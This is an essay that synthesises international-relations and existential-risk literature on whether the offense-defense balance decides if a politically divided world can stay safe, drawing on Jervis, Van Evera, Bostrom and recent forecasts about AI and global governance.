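# Does the safety of a politically divided world depend on whether technology favours attackers or defenders?

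## The question and the terms it needs

In its simplest form, the claim is that a world divided among many independent powers is safe if defending is easier than attacking, and unsafe otherwise. The relative ease of attacking and defending is called the offense-defense balance. The claim grew out of military studies, where scholars asked how easily one state could seize another's territory. Writers on artificial intelligence and biotechnology have since applied it to software, pathogens and drone swarms.

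Some versions of the claim are stronger than others. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) gave a mild one, in which AI that favours attack would leave states both more able to use force and more afraid of it, making arms races and war more likely, while AI that favours defence may have a steadying effect. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a much stronger claim in *d/acc* (2025). He holds that decentralised and democratic societies do best when defence is easy, and that when it is hard, a war of all against all will probably follow, and then rule by the strongest. This claim is stronger because a divided world might endure more frequent war for centuries, as Europe did, whereas rule by the strongest would end the division itself.

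### The argument in four premises

Getting from "attack is cheap" to "the powers must unite" takes four premises, and a critic can reject any of them.

1. Political fragmentation leaves many actors free to attack.
2. Technology sets how often attacks succeed and how much they destroy, so that where attack is cheap enough, catastrophe follows.
3. Unifying the world would remove the danger.
4. Nothing else would.

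If all four premises hold, a world in which technology favours attackers must unite or suffer catastrophe. The other half of the claim, that powers can coexist where technology favours defenders, depends only on premise 2, but it requires a strong reading of that premise, in which alliances, motives and luck matter much less than technology.

Much of this material comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition, which premise 1 describes,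 has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups inside their borders from doing things that nearly everyone abhors. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with one another when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, the world's actors have the usual human range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

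A more official source also supports premise 2. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that harms become less likely and less severe when the balance shifts toward defence, and more likely or more damaging when it shifts toward offence. But the frequency of attacks and the damage from each one need not rise together. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a game-theoretic paper, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states fare best when defenders have a large advantage. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. States fare worst when neither attackers nor defenders have a large advantage, because they pay for heavy armaments to deter attack and still fight long, destructive wars when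 deterrence fails. This result concerns states whose wars come to an end, so it gives little reassurance about a weapon that could kill a large share of humanity in one use.

Technology also bears on premise 1 because it affects how many actors can attack. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, a forum post by someone working on the spread of offensive AI capabilities, points out that the cost of training an advanced AI system falls quickly as algorithms improve. If such systems can help make cheap and extremely destructive weapons, the number of possible attackers grows from a few governments to a great many people, however the world is divided into states.

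Premise 4 has the most to establish, because it must rule out every alternative. Bostrom lists four ways of stabilising a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change the spread of human motives, police so effectively that almost nobody can carry out an attack, or govern globally. He sees only limited promise in the first two, which leaves policing and global governance. Better defences also matter, because a period of vulnerability ends once someone can stop the attack without too great a sacrifice. Anyone who expects such defences to arrive in time, or who thinks that treaties or the fear of retaliation will be enough, can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion.

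### Divided, multipolar and unified worlds

Political fragmentation is the division of the world among independent powers with no authority above them. The present world is fragmented in this sense, since even the United Nations cannot force a nuclear-armed state to obey it.

Polarity describes how strength is distributed, whereas fragmentation describes how authority is divided. A multipolar world has several powers of comparable strength, and a unipolar world has one that no other can resist. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay, applies both terms to AI systems in a thought experiment where each new superintelligent system has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of being ruled by a system that shares its values. If a large number coexist, roughly a tenth of them will share those values. The unipolar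 outcome therefore depends entirely on the values of one system, and much the same is true when the sole ruler is human.

A unified world is one in which a single authority can enforce its security decisions everywhere. An agency that could inspect and shut down any weapons laboratory would qualify, even if it left taxes, schools and most criminal law to national governments, and so would a conqueror. How attractive premise 3 looks depends a good deal on which of the two one has in mind, since states might create such an agency by treaty but nobody would choose a conqueror.

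### The balance as a ratio of costs

Nearly all accounts agree on the informal definition of the balance, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) observe in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, but they differ beyond that. The usual measure compares what each side must spend. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity, defines the balance this way, as the comparative investment needed for victory. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in which a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has spent $1 million on its defence. With the attacker's cost written first, the balance is 3:1 and favours defence. At 1:3 it would favour attack, since one dollar of offence could overcome three dollars of defence. A form of conflict is defense-dominant when defence costs less than attack, and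 offense-dominant when attack costs less. The ratio may change as both sides spend more, which is the main subject of Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper.

Garfinkel and Dafoe define the offence-defence balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so strictly speaking there is no single balance. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with three invented countries and the same weapons in every case. To take half the territory of mountainous Nationplace, Countryland must spend three times what Nationplace spends on defence, a balance of 3:1. If Countryland wants the whole territory, Nationplace must spread its small population more thinly, and the ratio might fall to 1:1. If Countryland instead attacks Stateground, whose position is exposed, the ratio might be 1:2.

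Differences in wealth and organisation can have a similar effect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, notes that the costs of creating and managing a capable organisation fall unevenly on different actors. AI might therefore help well-resourced defenders against cyberattack while trailing companies and states fall further behind. A claim that AI favours offence needs to specify who is attacking whom, and for what purpose.

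Garfinkel and Dafoe treat first-strike advantage, the gain from attacking before the other side does, as separate from the balance. Suppose that attackers must spend three times as much as defenders to overcome an alert defence, but that a surprise attack would catch the defenders unprepared. The balance is 3:1, yet each side still has reason to fear waiting. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay about a future in which many people command very capable AI systems that follow their orders, predicts that whoever attacks first will probably win. That prediction is about first-strike advantage, and it could be true even if defenders could cheaply repel an attack they saw coming.

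### Conquest, retaliation and the lone attacker

The earliest writing on the balance was about capturing territory by defeating an army. Destroying a place is a different objective, and usually an easier one. A conqueror has to beat the defending forces, move in and then control the population, while someone who only wants to destroy a city has to get one weapon through. The same invention can shift the two balances in opposite directions. Nuclear weapons made the great powers' cities far easier to destroy and the powers themselves far harder to conquer. The history of fortresses, trenches and tanks is mostly evidence about conquest, so it is an uncertain guide to the catastrophes in premise 2, which mostly involve destruction.

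A power can prevent an attack by denial, which means stopping the attack itself with walls, interceptors, vaccines or software patches. It can also use deterrence by punishment, threatening retaliation so heavy that nobody attacks. The cost ratio measures only denial. By that measure the Cold War looked hopeless, because neither superpower could have stopped a full missile attack by the other. But by the mid-1960s both had a reasonably secure ability to hit back after absorbing a first blow, and Bostrom reports a wide belief among nuclear strategists that this made the standoff stable. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although Bostrom also cites scholars who think this took a good deal of luck. If punishment can keep the peace where denial fails, premise 4 is doubtful.

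The threat of punishment deters an attack only if the retaliating force can survive the first strike. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track. It would greatly weaken the threat of retaliation that protects cities, even though it would make the cities no easier to hit.

Retaliation also requires an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. States generally fit that description, but a non-state attacker (a person or group without a government's resources) may not. Bostrom therefore treats two dangers separately. The first is that powerful actors with ordinary motives gain an incentive to cause mass destruction, for example because striking first has become safe. The second is that destruction becomes so easy that small groups can manage it. Ordinary incentives then hardly matter, because among enough people somebody will want to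 do it. If a million people could each carry out an attack, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be about 63 per cent.

The danger depends on how much damage one attempt can do. Bostrom compares two projects, each needing five semi-skilled people and a year of work. If the project produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, the great majority of cities might escape. If it produces a biological agent that could kill billions from one point of release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

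The remedy differs as well. Preventing war between states requires some authority above them, while stopping a lone attacker requires policing inside them, and Bostrom thinks a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far more of both. A world government with a weak police force might end war but leave the world almost as exposed to an attack from a basement laboratory as it is now. If policing were left to nearly two hundred separate states, even strict policing in most of them would leave attackers a refuge in any that was lax. Premise 3 could hold for war but fail for terrorism.

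### Four positions

When the world is divided among many powers, people and ideas suppressed by one government can go elsewhere. A dissident can cross a border, and a banned book can be published in another country. A single world authority could block such escapes everywhere at once, and no outside power would remain to undo this.

Robert Jervis and later theorists of international politics hold that an advantage for attackers makes a divided world more dangerous, because the steps states take for their own safety then threaten their neighbours. A more drastic position, built on premises like Bostrom's, is that attackers will eventually win, so the world must put its security under one authority. Buterin would keep the world divided and speed up technologies that favour defence without concentrating power. Sceptics deny that the balance between attack and defence determines whether a divided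 world is safe at all. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* gives their alternative, which is that peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation.

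## Why an advantage for attackers might make a divided world dangerous

According to offense-defense theory, war becomes more likely as conquest becomes easier. A greedy government will obviously attack more often if attacking is easier. More surprisingly, on this view, ease of attack can also drive two governments into a war that neither wanted, even if both only want to keep what they have.

### The security dilemma

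A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic statement of the problem. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but states can rarely protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British saw an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but that they often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

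Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to show why peaceful states may still fail to cooperate. The hunters can trap a stag if they work together, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter's first choice is to trap the stag together. His second is to chase a rabbit while the others stay at their posts, his third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and his last is to stay at his post while another hunter leaves. In the table below, two states, A and B, have the same order of preference, with waiting in place of hunting the stag and attacking in place of chasing a rabbit. The numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

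| | Attack costly, B waits | Attack costly, B attacks | Attack cheap, B waits | Attack cheap, B attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 3, 5 | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both states like peace best in either case, but a state that wrongly trusts the other loses more when technology favours attackers. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will wait. When technology favours defenders, waiting is worth 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) to A and attacking is worth 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so A should wait if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B will do the same. When technology favours attackers, waiting is worth 10*p* and attacking is worth 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so A should wait only if it puts the chance above four in five. B faces the same calculation. A knows this, so it has a reason to trust B less, which in turn gives B a reason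 to trust A less, and so on.

If conquest became so profitable that attacking a waiting neighbour was worth 11, the game would turn into the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Jervis points out that players can still cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they expect to keep meeting indefinitely. But a successful conquest removes one of the players, so this is less reassuring for war than for trade.

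Jervis thinks the strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of ending up in A's position in the top right of the table. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its neighbour does instead of having to guess. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore minor upheavals on the Continent because it would have time to stop an aggressor whose intentions had become clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would be in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs. Jervis adds that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has either to join a larger and more secure unit or to arm heavily and attack early. The theory therefore included early on the idea that ease of attack pushes states toward union, although his article is mostly about states that stay separate.

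The cost ratio also affects arms races. Suppose the same forces can attack or defend, and the balance is 3:1. If A adds $9 million of forces, B can restore its safety with $3 million, A can answer with $1 million, and the race soon ends. At 1:2, B would need $18 million to offset A's first $9 million, A would then need $36 million, and the race would continue until one side ran out of money or attacked. Jervis treats this ratio and the first-strike advantage as two aspects of one balance, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe separate them. Jervis links the ratio mainly to arms races and the first-strike advantage to the danger of war in a crisis.

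He also argues that if defence has enough of an advantage and the states are roughly equal in size, aggression becomes almost impossible, and the lack of any authority above the states matters relatively little.

### Four worlds

Jervis gives almost as much weight to a second variable, whether weapons that protect a state look different from weapons that threaten its neighbours. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought they never did, and said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts much of this. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. But a fixed fort cannot occupy territory, and Russia's railways, built to a broader gauge than its neighbours', hindered any army crossing the border, including Russia's own.

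Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | A security dilemma, but states can probably live with it. Example: most periods of history |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: nuclear powers that rely on missile submarines which their rivals can track | Doubly stable. Example: Europe in the 1900s, if its leaders had understood the available weapons |

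In the doubly dangerous world, a state that wants only to keep its territory must buy the same arms as a conqueror, and its best protection is to strike first. Jervis says no real case fits this description completely. Most of history belongs in the top right, because attacking a fortified position is usually hard and states back their fortifications with armies and mobile guns that could also support an attack.

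Missile submarines are poor weapons for hunting other submarines, so a state that wants to disarm its rival must build separate forces to do it. A state could show its good intentions by not building them. If such forces worked well, however, each side would be tempted to build them anyway rather than rely on the other's fear of retaliation. Bostrom imagines technology that would make them work well, but Jervis thought it unlikely to arrive. As long as it does not, he thinks the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons has the same effects as an advantage for defence, since both sides can have it at once and neither gains by striking first.

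### From easy conquest to war

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, expanded Jervis's argument into a list of ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. By "easy" he means easier than usual. He thinks conquest is almost never easier than defence, so the cost ratio might still have favoured defenders in many of the periods he calls offense-dominant. He also counts geography, alliances and the popularity of governments, along with weapons, as parts of the offense-defense balance, so even if easy conquest causes war, it does not follow that technology does.

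The most direct danger is opportunistic expansion. When conquest is easy, an attempt requires less sacrifice and is more likely to succeed, and a decisive victory leaves the victim too weak to take revenge, so even fairly moderate governments are tempted. Another danger is defensive expansion, which is driven by fear. A state whose borders are hard to hold wants its neighbours' high ground and raw materials to help it survive. Its neighbours have the same worry, and they know that a rival can use a small gain to make a larger one, so they resist fiercely. Each government comes to expect aggression from the others and grows more aggressive in response.

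Pre-emption, which means striking because the other side seems about to strike, depends on how much a surprise attack can change. Van Evera imagines a surprise attack that turns a state's 2:1 inferiority in forces into a 2:1 superiority. If attackers need a 3:1 superiority to conquer, neither state can conquer the other before or after the attack. If they need only 1.5:1, the state that strikes first could have been conquered before the attack but can conquer its rival afterwards.

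The same calculation applies over years as well as days. A state whose strength is slowly declining has a limited time in which it can still win a war. When small shifts in strength decide who can conquer whom, its generals can make a good case for attacking before that time runs out.

An advantage for attackers also makes diplomacy harder. A government that believes its survival depends on winning a dispute may resort to a fait accompli, acting without warning so that its rivals must either give way or fight. It cannot then back down without losing face. Such a move requires secrecy, so only a few people plan it and nobody else can point out its flaws. Governments also hide their forces and war plans more carefully when a leak could lead to their conquest. Rivals who cannot see each other's strength may underestimate it and start a war they expect to win. They may also discover a military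 build-up only when the other side is already pulling ahead, and they have no good way to check whether anyone is keeping an arms control agreement.

Secrecy in turn speeds up arms racing, since a government that must guess at its rival's forces will prepare for the worst. The expectation of a short war also speeds it up. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing army, saying that reservists would need three to four weeks to mobilise and the war would be decided by then. States also shift their spending toward attack because it works better, which makes conquest easier still.

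The political scientist James Fearon objected that easy conquest should make governments more careful, because war would carry a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but says there are very few historical examples of policymakers who reasoned this way. He also grants that easy conquest gives peaceful states a stronger motive to help one another, since each can see that its neighbour's fall might lead to its own. He judges that the dangers outweigh this benefit, but that judgement involves weighing many opposing effects, and much depends on how alliances behave.

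### The false belief in attack before 1914

Jervis places Europe in the 1900s twice in his table, once in the most dangerous world, based on what most observers believed, and once in the safest, based on the actual advantage of defenders. Prussia had won quick victories with fairly few losses under Bismarck, and most observers expected the next war to follow the same pattern. In fact, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches had given defenders an enormous advantage. Van Evera adds that railways also helped defenders, who could rush troops to any threatened point by train, while invaders found the lines destroyed or built to a different gauge.

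By 1914 all the European powers believed that attackers had the advantage and had adopted offensive war plans. Van Evera finds nine of his ten mechanisms for how war starts at work, all except a reluctance to negotiate. Germany and Austria started the July crisis with a fait accompli, partly to close a window of vulnerability that a recent arms race on land had opened. Russia and France then mobilised pre-emptively. Secrecy about military plans led to blunders in managing the crisis.

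That same summer, Jervis points out, the navies prepared to defend themselves and waited, while the armies of the same countries rushed at one another. Everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it suicidal to attack a fleet in port. The armies and navies served countries with the same ambitions and hostility, but the armies expected a greater reward for moving first.

The belief in attack had some reasoning behind it. Alfred von Schlieffen, who drew up Germany's plan to defeat France quickly before turning on Russia, understood that modern firepower favoured troops in trenches, but he thought an army could go round the trenches and that Russia would mobilise slowly enough to allow it. Historians of the period offer two broader explanations for the mistake. One is that generals tend to prefer offensive plans, and civilians had little control over them before 1914.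 The other is that people tend to expect the next war to resemble the last one.

Jervis admits that the theory cannot easily explain why the same powers, with much the same beliefs, settled a series of earlier crises without a general war.

The 1914 case supports the claim that a perceived advantage for attackers leads to war, but it counts against the idea that strong defences are enough to prevent one. Leaders' mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage helped to start the war, which the defenders' actual advantage then made long and terrible. A weapon that favours defenders will not calm a crisis if the governments involved think it favours attackers, and they are most likely to be wrong about weapons not yet used in a major war.

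### Allies in a world of many powers

Most of these mechanisms could operate between just two states. Having several great powers adds the problem of allies, which *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) examines. The paper starts from the theorist Kenneth Waltz's view that states in a multipolar world are prone to two opposite mistakes. They may tie themselves so tightly to an ally that its quarrels drag them into war, like prisoners on a chain gang when one of them falls off a cliff. Or they may pass the buck, leaving others to stop an aggressor. The two superpowers in a bipolar world are less prone to either mistake, because neither depends on its small allies for survival and no third power could do the fighting for them.

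Waltz did not say which mistake to expect, but Christensen and Snyder argue that it depends on whether leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage. If leaders think an aggressor could crush an ally in weeks, they must promise help in advance and send it at once. If they think the ally could hold out for years, they can let the two sides exhaust each other and join the war later or not at all.

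Russia's behaviour in 1914 illustrates the chain gang. As late as 1910 its staff officers resisted French requests for an early offensive against Germany because they did not want to attack before their army was ready. Soon afterwards they came to think that the first battles in the west would decide the war, and that a beaten France might make a separate peace and leave Russia to fight on alone. In August 1914 Russia therefore invaded East Prussia without waiting for its full army or even for the attacking units' supply trains. The Germans moved two army corps east to meet the invasion, which may have helped France slightly. At Tannenberg they encircled and destroyed a Russian army of a hundred thousand men. Britain, protected by the Channel, could limit its first contribution to about four divisions.

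This pattern also reduces the flexibility that a world of many powers might otherwise have. Jervis says that quick wars force states to recruit their allies beforehand, an observation he takes from George Quester's 1977 book *Offense and Defense in the International System*, which made many of these points earlier. The powers then tend to form two hostile camps in peacetime. Jervis is unsure whether this makes war more likely, but he thinks it raises tension and makes cooperation harder.

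By the 1930s leaders had concluded from the trench warfare of the First World War that defenders had the advantage, and this belief misled them. In September 1938, when Germany threatened Czechoslovakia, Hitler would have needed most of his army to defeat the Czechs' thirty-four divisions. Christensen and Snyder put the French advantage on Germany's western border at seven to one, and Germany had finished only 5 per cent of its fortifications there, but France did not fight. By the time France went to war over Poland a year later, those fortifications had grown from 517 bunkers to 11,283. Stalin expected France and Britain to hold Germany for a long time without his help, and according to Khrushchev he was astonished when France collapsed in 1940. Hitler had meanwhile conquered his victims one at a time, and by 1941 he had gained enough industry and raw materials for a long war against the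 Soviet Union.

This is a problem for the simple claim that defence means safety. The governments that wanted peace believed defence was strong, and that belief made aggression easier. A supporter of the claim can reply that those governments were mistaken, and Christensen and Snyder agree that the trouble in both periods arose because the beliefs were wrong. If defence had been as strong as Stalin thought, leaving France to fight alone would have done him little harm.

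The reply works only if each likely victim can hold out by itself. Jervis argued that strong defence would keep states safe if they were roughly equal in size, but a world of many powers usually contains some small ones. A balance between attack and defence that would let France stop Germany may not save Czechoslovakia. Although strong defences make an aggressor easier to resist, they also make it more tempting to leave the resistance to others. If the larger powers stand aside, the aggressor becomes stronger with each conquest until the balance no longer protects them either.

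It is less certain how far beliefs about defence caused the buck-passing. In 1938 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that attacking the German fortifications would be "a modernized Somme", but then told the British prime minister that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder acknowledge that French leaders often chose their military estimates to suit a policy they already wanted. They still think the policy reflected a real belief in defence, because a France that cared only about avoiding casualties would not have guaranteed Poland in 1939. Their evidence comes from two periods in one region, where potential allies lay on opposite sides of a common enemy. Richey has since applied the theory to America's alliances in Asia in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific* (2020), and expects rivalry between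 China and the United States to leave the allies less room to hedge.

Van Evera doubts that the powers of the 1930s would have been safer if they had all believed that attackers had the advantage. Britain, France and the Soviet Union would have worked harder to contain Hitler, but they would also have been quicker to attack. He thinks one of the early crises, such as the German army's return to the Rhineland or the seizure of Austria, would probably have set off the war, with the Allies attacking first.

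## The case for ending fragmentation because attackers will win

Divided worlds have survived the dangers that Jervis and Van Evera described, though often with terrible losses. Other writers expect weapons to become so much stronger than defences that a divided world will not survive them, and conclude that the powers must put their security under one authority before that happens. The argument dates from the early years of the atomic bomb, and writers on AI have recently revived it.

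### The nuclear version

In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseen happened, one of three things would occur by the end of the century: human life would end, a catastrophic loss of population would return the survivors to barbarism, or a single government would hold all the major weapons of war. He expected the quarrel between the Soviet Union and the Western democracies to continue until the Soviets had a considerable store of atomic bombs, and then to lead to atomic war. He doubted that this war would kill everyone. But if it was indecisive and organised states survived, he expected "a period of feverish technical development", after which another war could cause human extinction.

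In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), the political scientist John Herz, who had coined the term "security dilemma", argued that people end up under the rule of whatever unit can protect them. A medieval baron could protect people behind castle walls until artillery could break the walls. Protection then passed to larger states with fortified frontiers. Herz compared these frontiers to a hard shell, because an enemy had to break through them before it could harm the people inside. Blockades, propaganda and bombers weakened the shell, and nuclear weapons made it useless, because an enemy could destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army. If the pattern held, protection would have to pass to a larger unit again, and the only larger unit left was one that covered the whole world.

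The last step of this argument is the weak one. Artillery enlarged states partly because kings could afford it and most barons could not, so kings could absorb the barons' lands. Nuclear weapons gave neither superpower such an advantage once both had them. Herz withdrew much of his prediction in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), after seeing dozens of new states emerge from the colonial empires and the nuclear powers grow wary of using force across borders.

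Daniel Deudney rebuilt the argument in *Bounding Power* (2007) around how much violence neighbours can do to one another, and how quickly. Thomas Hobbes thought that individuals cannot live safely without a government, because even the weakest can kill the strongest in his sleep. States could manage without one because they were much harder to destroy. A state that lost a battle usually had time to raise another army or find an ally. Deudney claims that nuclear weapons have put states in the position of Hobbes's individuals, so anarchy among them is no longer workable.

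He favours a union whose members restrain one another, above all through mutual control of nuclear arms, rather than an all-powerful world government, which he regards as a security threat itself. His model is the early United States, whose member states kept their own militias. Such a union would count as a unified world only if it could enforce its rules on a member that wanted to leave.

### Why Russell's forecast failed

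The century ended without a nuclear war or a world government. The reasons were disputed in 2026, after David Matolcsi, writing about AI in a personal capacity, made a forecast much like Russell's. Matolcsi thinks Russell was overconfident but not foolish, and puts the real chance of nuclear war or something close to world government by 2000 at about 50 per cent. He thinks Russell failed to foresee that technological progress would stop accelerating. Hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and nobody had built a reliable defence against long-range missiles, so the standoff had no chance to break down. Matolcsi expects AI to end this slow period and make Russell's prediction come true.

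A critic replied that the dates do not fit. People usually date the slowdown from the 1970s, and weapons improved enormously just after Russell wrote. By 1954 the United States had tested a bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Russell's forecast of an atomic war also did not depend on further inventions, since he expected it as soon as the Soviet Union had enough bombs of the existing kind. The critic's explanation is that nuclear technology happened to make retaliation easy and defence hard, and that the superpowers then cooperated in ways Russell had not expected. For instance, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences helped keep each side vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

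Matolcsi accepted that Russell was "pretty wrong", and gave more weight to deterrence. Politicians on both sides in the 1950s still talked of nuclear war as winnable, and Russell thought one of them would eventually act on that idea. Later leaders realised that nobody could win. Matolcsi still attributes this change of mind to the slow pace of military technology, because a working missile shield would have made victory seem possible again.

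The remaining explanation is luck. Since the Cold War ended, historians with access to secret archives have found a series of incidents that seem to have brought the world close to disaster, although Bostrom notes that they disagree about how close. Fifty years without nuclear war cannot settle how great the danger was. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one from 1950 to 2000 would have been about 8 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been about 60 per cent. The record therefore counts heavily against Russell's near-certainty, but it fits a moderately dangerous standoff about as well as a safe one.

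Someone else in the discussion suggested that Russell had been half right, because by 2000 the United States had no serious rival. Matolcsi rejected this argument, although it supported his own side. He pointed out that China and Russia still had nuclear weapons, so America could not have forced either to disarm, and that its lead did not last.

### The urn of inventions

Russell, Herz and Deudney were reasoning about one weapon, but Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis applies the argument to inventions nobody has made yet. He compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far through luck rather than caution.

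His main illustration changes one fact of physics so that a nuclear bomb needs only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but this became clear only after Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In the imagined world, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had closed its physics departments, thousands of expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would have been nearly hopeless. Before long, some of the many people able to destroy a city would have done it, out of hatred or delusion, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

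That invention would devastate a world that still has weak policing inside states and no authority above them, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He describes four types of vulnerability, which need different remedies.

| Type | Example | Who causes the disaster | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials | The few people who want mass destruction | Preventive policing, plus global governance where a state refuses to police |
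| 2a, "safe first strike" | A nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation | Powerful states with ordinary motives | Global governance |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Emissions heat the planet by 15 to 20°C instead of about 3°C | Very many people, each doing slight harm for gain | Global governance, with stronger policing only where the harmful acts are hard to detect |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment turns the Earth into a strange form of matter | People who believe they are acting safely | More caution and study, with no guarantee |

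Scientists have already made the kind of error that could lead to the last type of disaster, far-fetched as it sounds. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Before a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, their successors predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Global governance offers little protection against this type, because Bostrom defines it as one where even well-coordinated governments would have gone ahead.

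Only the first two types involve an attacker. Bostrom's case for global governance therefore depends only partly on the offense-defense balance, and the danger from worse global warming would remain even if every weapon had a cheap defence.

He also explains why making people less violent would do little good. Nobody knows whether destroying civilisation with a type-1 weapon would take one attacker or many thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of three to six orders of magnitude, halving the number of people willing to use such a weapon covers only about a third of one order of magnitude. By Bostrom's figures, that removes roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the risk. Changing attitudes could do more to prevent a safe first strike, because only a few governments would have to change. Two nuclear powers that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do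 would have much less reason to fear one.

For type 1, then, he turns to policing of a kind no state has attempted. In his most extreme sketch, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, AI watches for suspicious activity, and officers review whatever it flags. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. But surveillance at home cannot stop a government from starting a war, and the same powers might make a type-2a danger worse, since the bloodiest wars in history have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their people very effectively.

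Bostrom doubts that the world would have time to unite against a black ball if it waited until one appeared. The superpowers lived with an obvious danger of annihilation for decades and agreed only on limited disarmament. A laboratory result that anyone could turn into a weapon might leave only days or hours. He suggests building the means of surveillance early and leaving them mostly unused, though he admits that their existence alone would make oppression easier. The global authority he has in mind could be limited to disputes in which failure would mean devastation. A single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would also satisfy the hypothesis.

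Bostrom gives no probability that the urn contains a black ball, and says the reason to build such institutions is only as strong as that probability. None of his four main examples has happened. Humanity has survived its inventions so far, which is some evidence that black balls are rare. That evidence is weaker if future inventions differ in kind from past ones, for instance by letting one person do what used to take a government. Judging how far AI and biology have moved in that direction requires evidence about those fields, which the urn metaphor doesn't provide.

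### Can armed rivals last?

Matolcsi thinks it is possible but unlikely that no power or coalition will ever gain control of the world. Hostile powers would have to keep pointing missiles at one another indefinitely, while their AI systems improved and their rivalry spread into space. In all that time, no side could gain a big enough lead to disarm the rest, unless it chose not to use that lead. He instead expects a stable worldwide monopoly on force, probably within the lifetime of people now alive.

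Matolcsi tests this expectation on *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States, China and other countries agree to slow AI development. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others as the scenario's authors, and describes it as a best guess at a good outcome, unlike their darker earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The countries keep their missiles for most of the story, but by the end nobody seems to worry about them, and Matolcsi thinks the story doesn't explain why.

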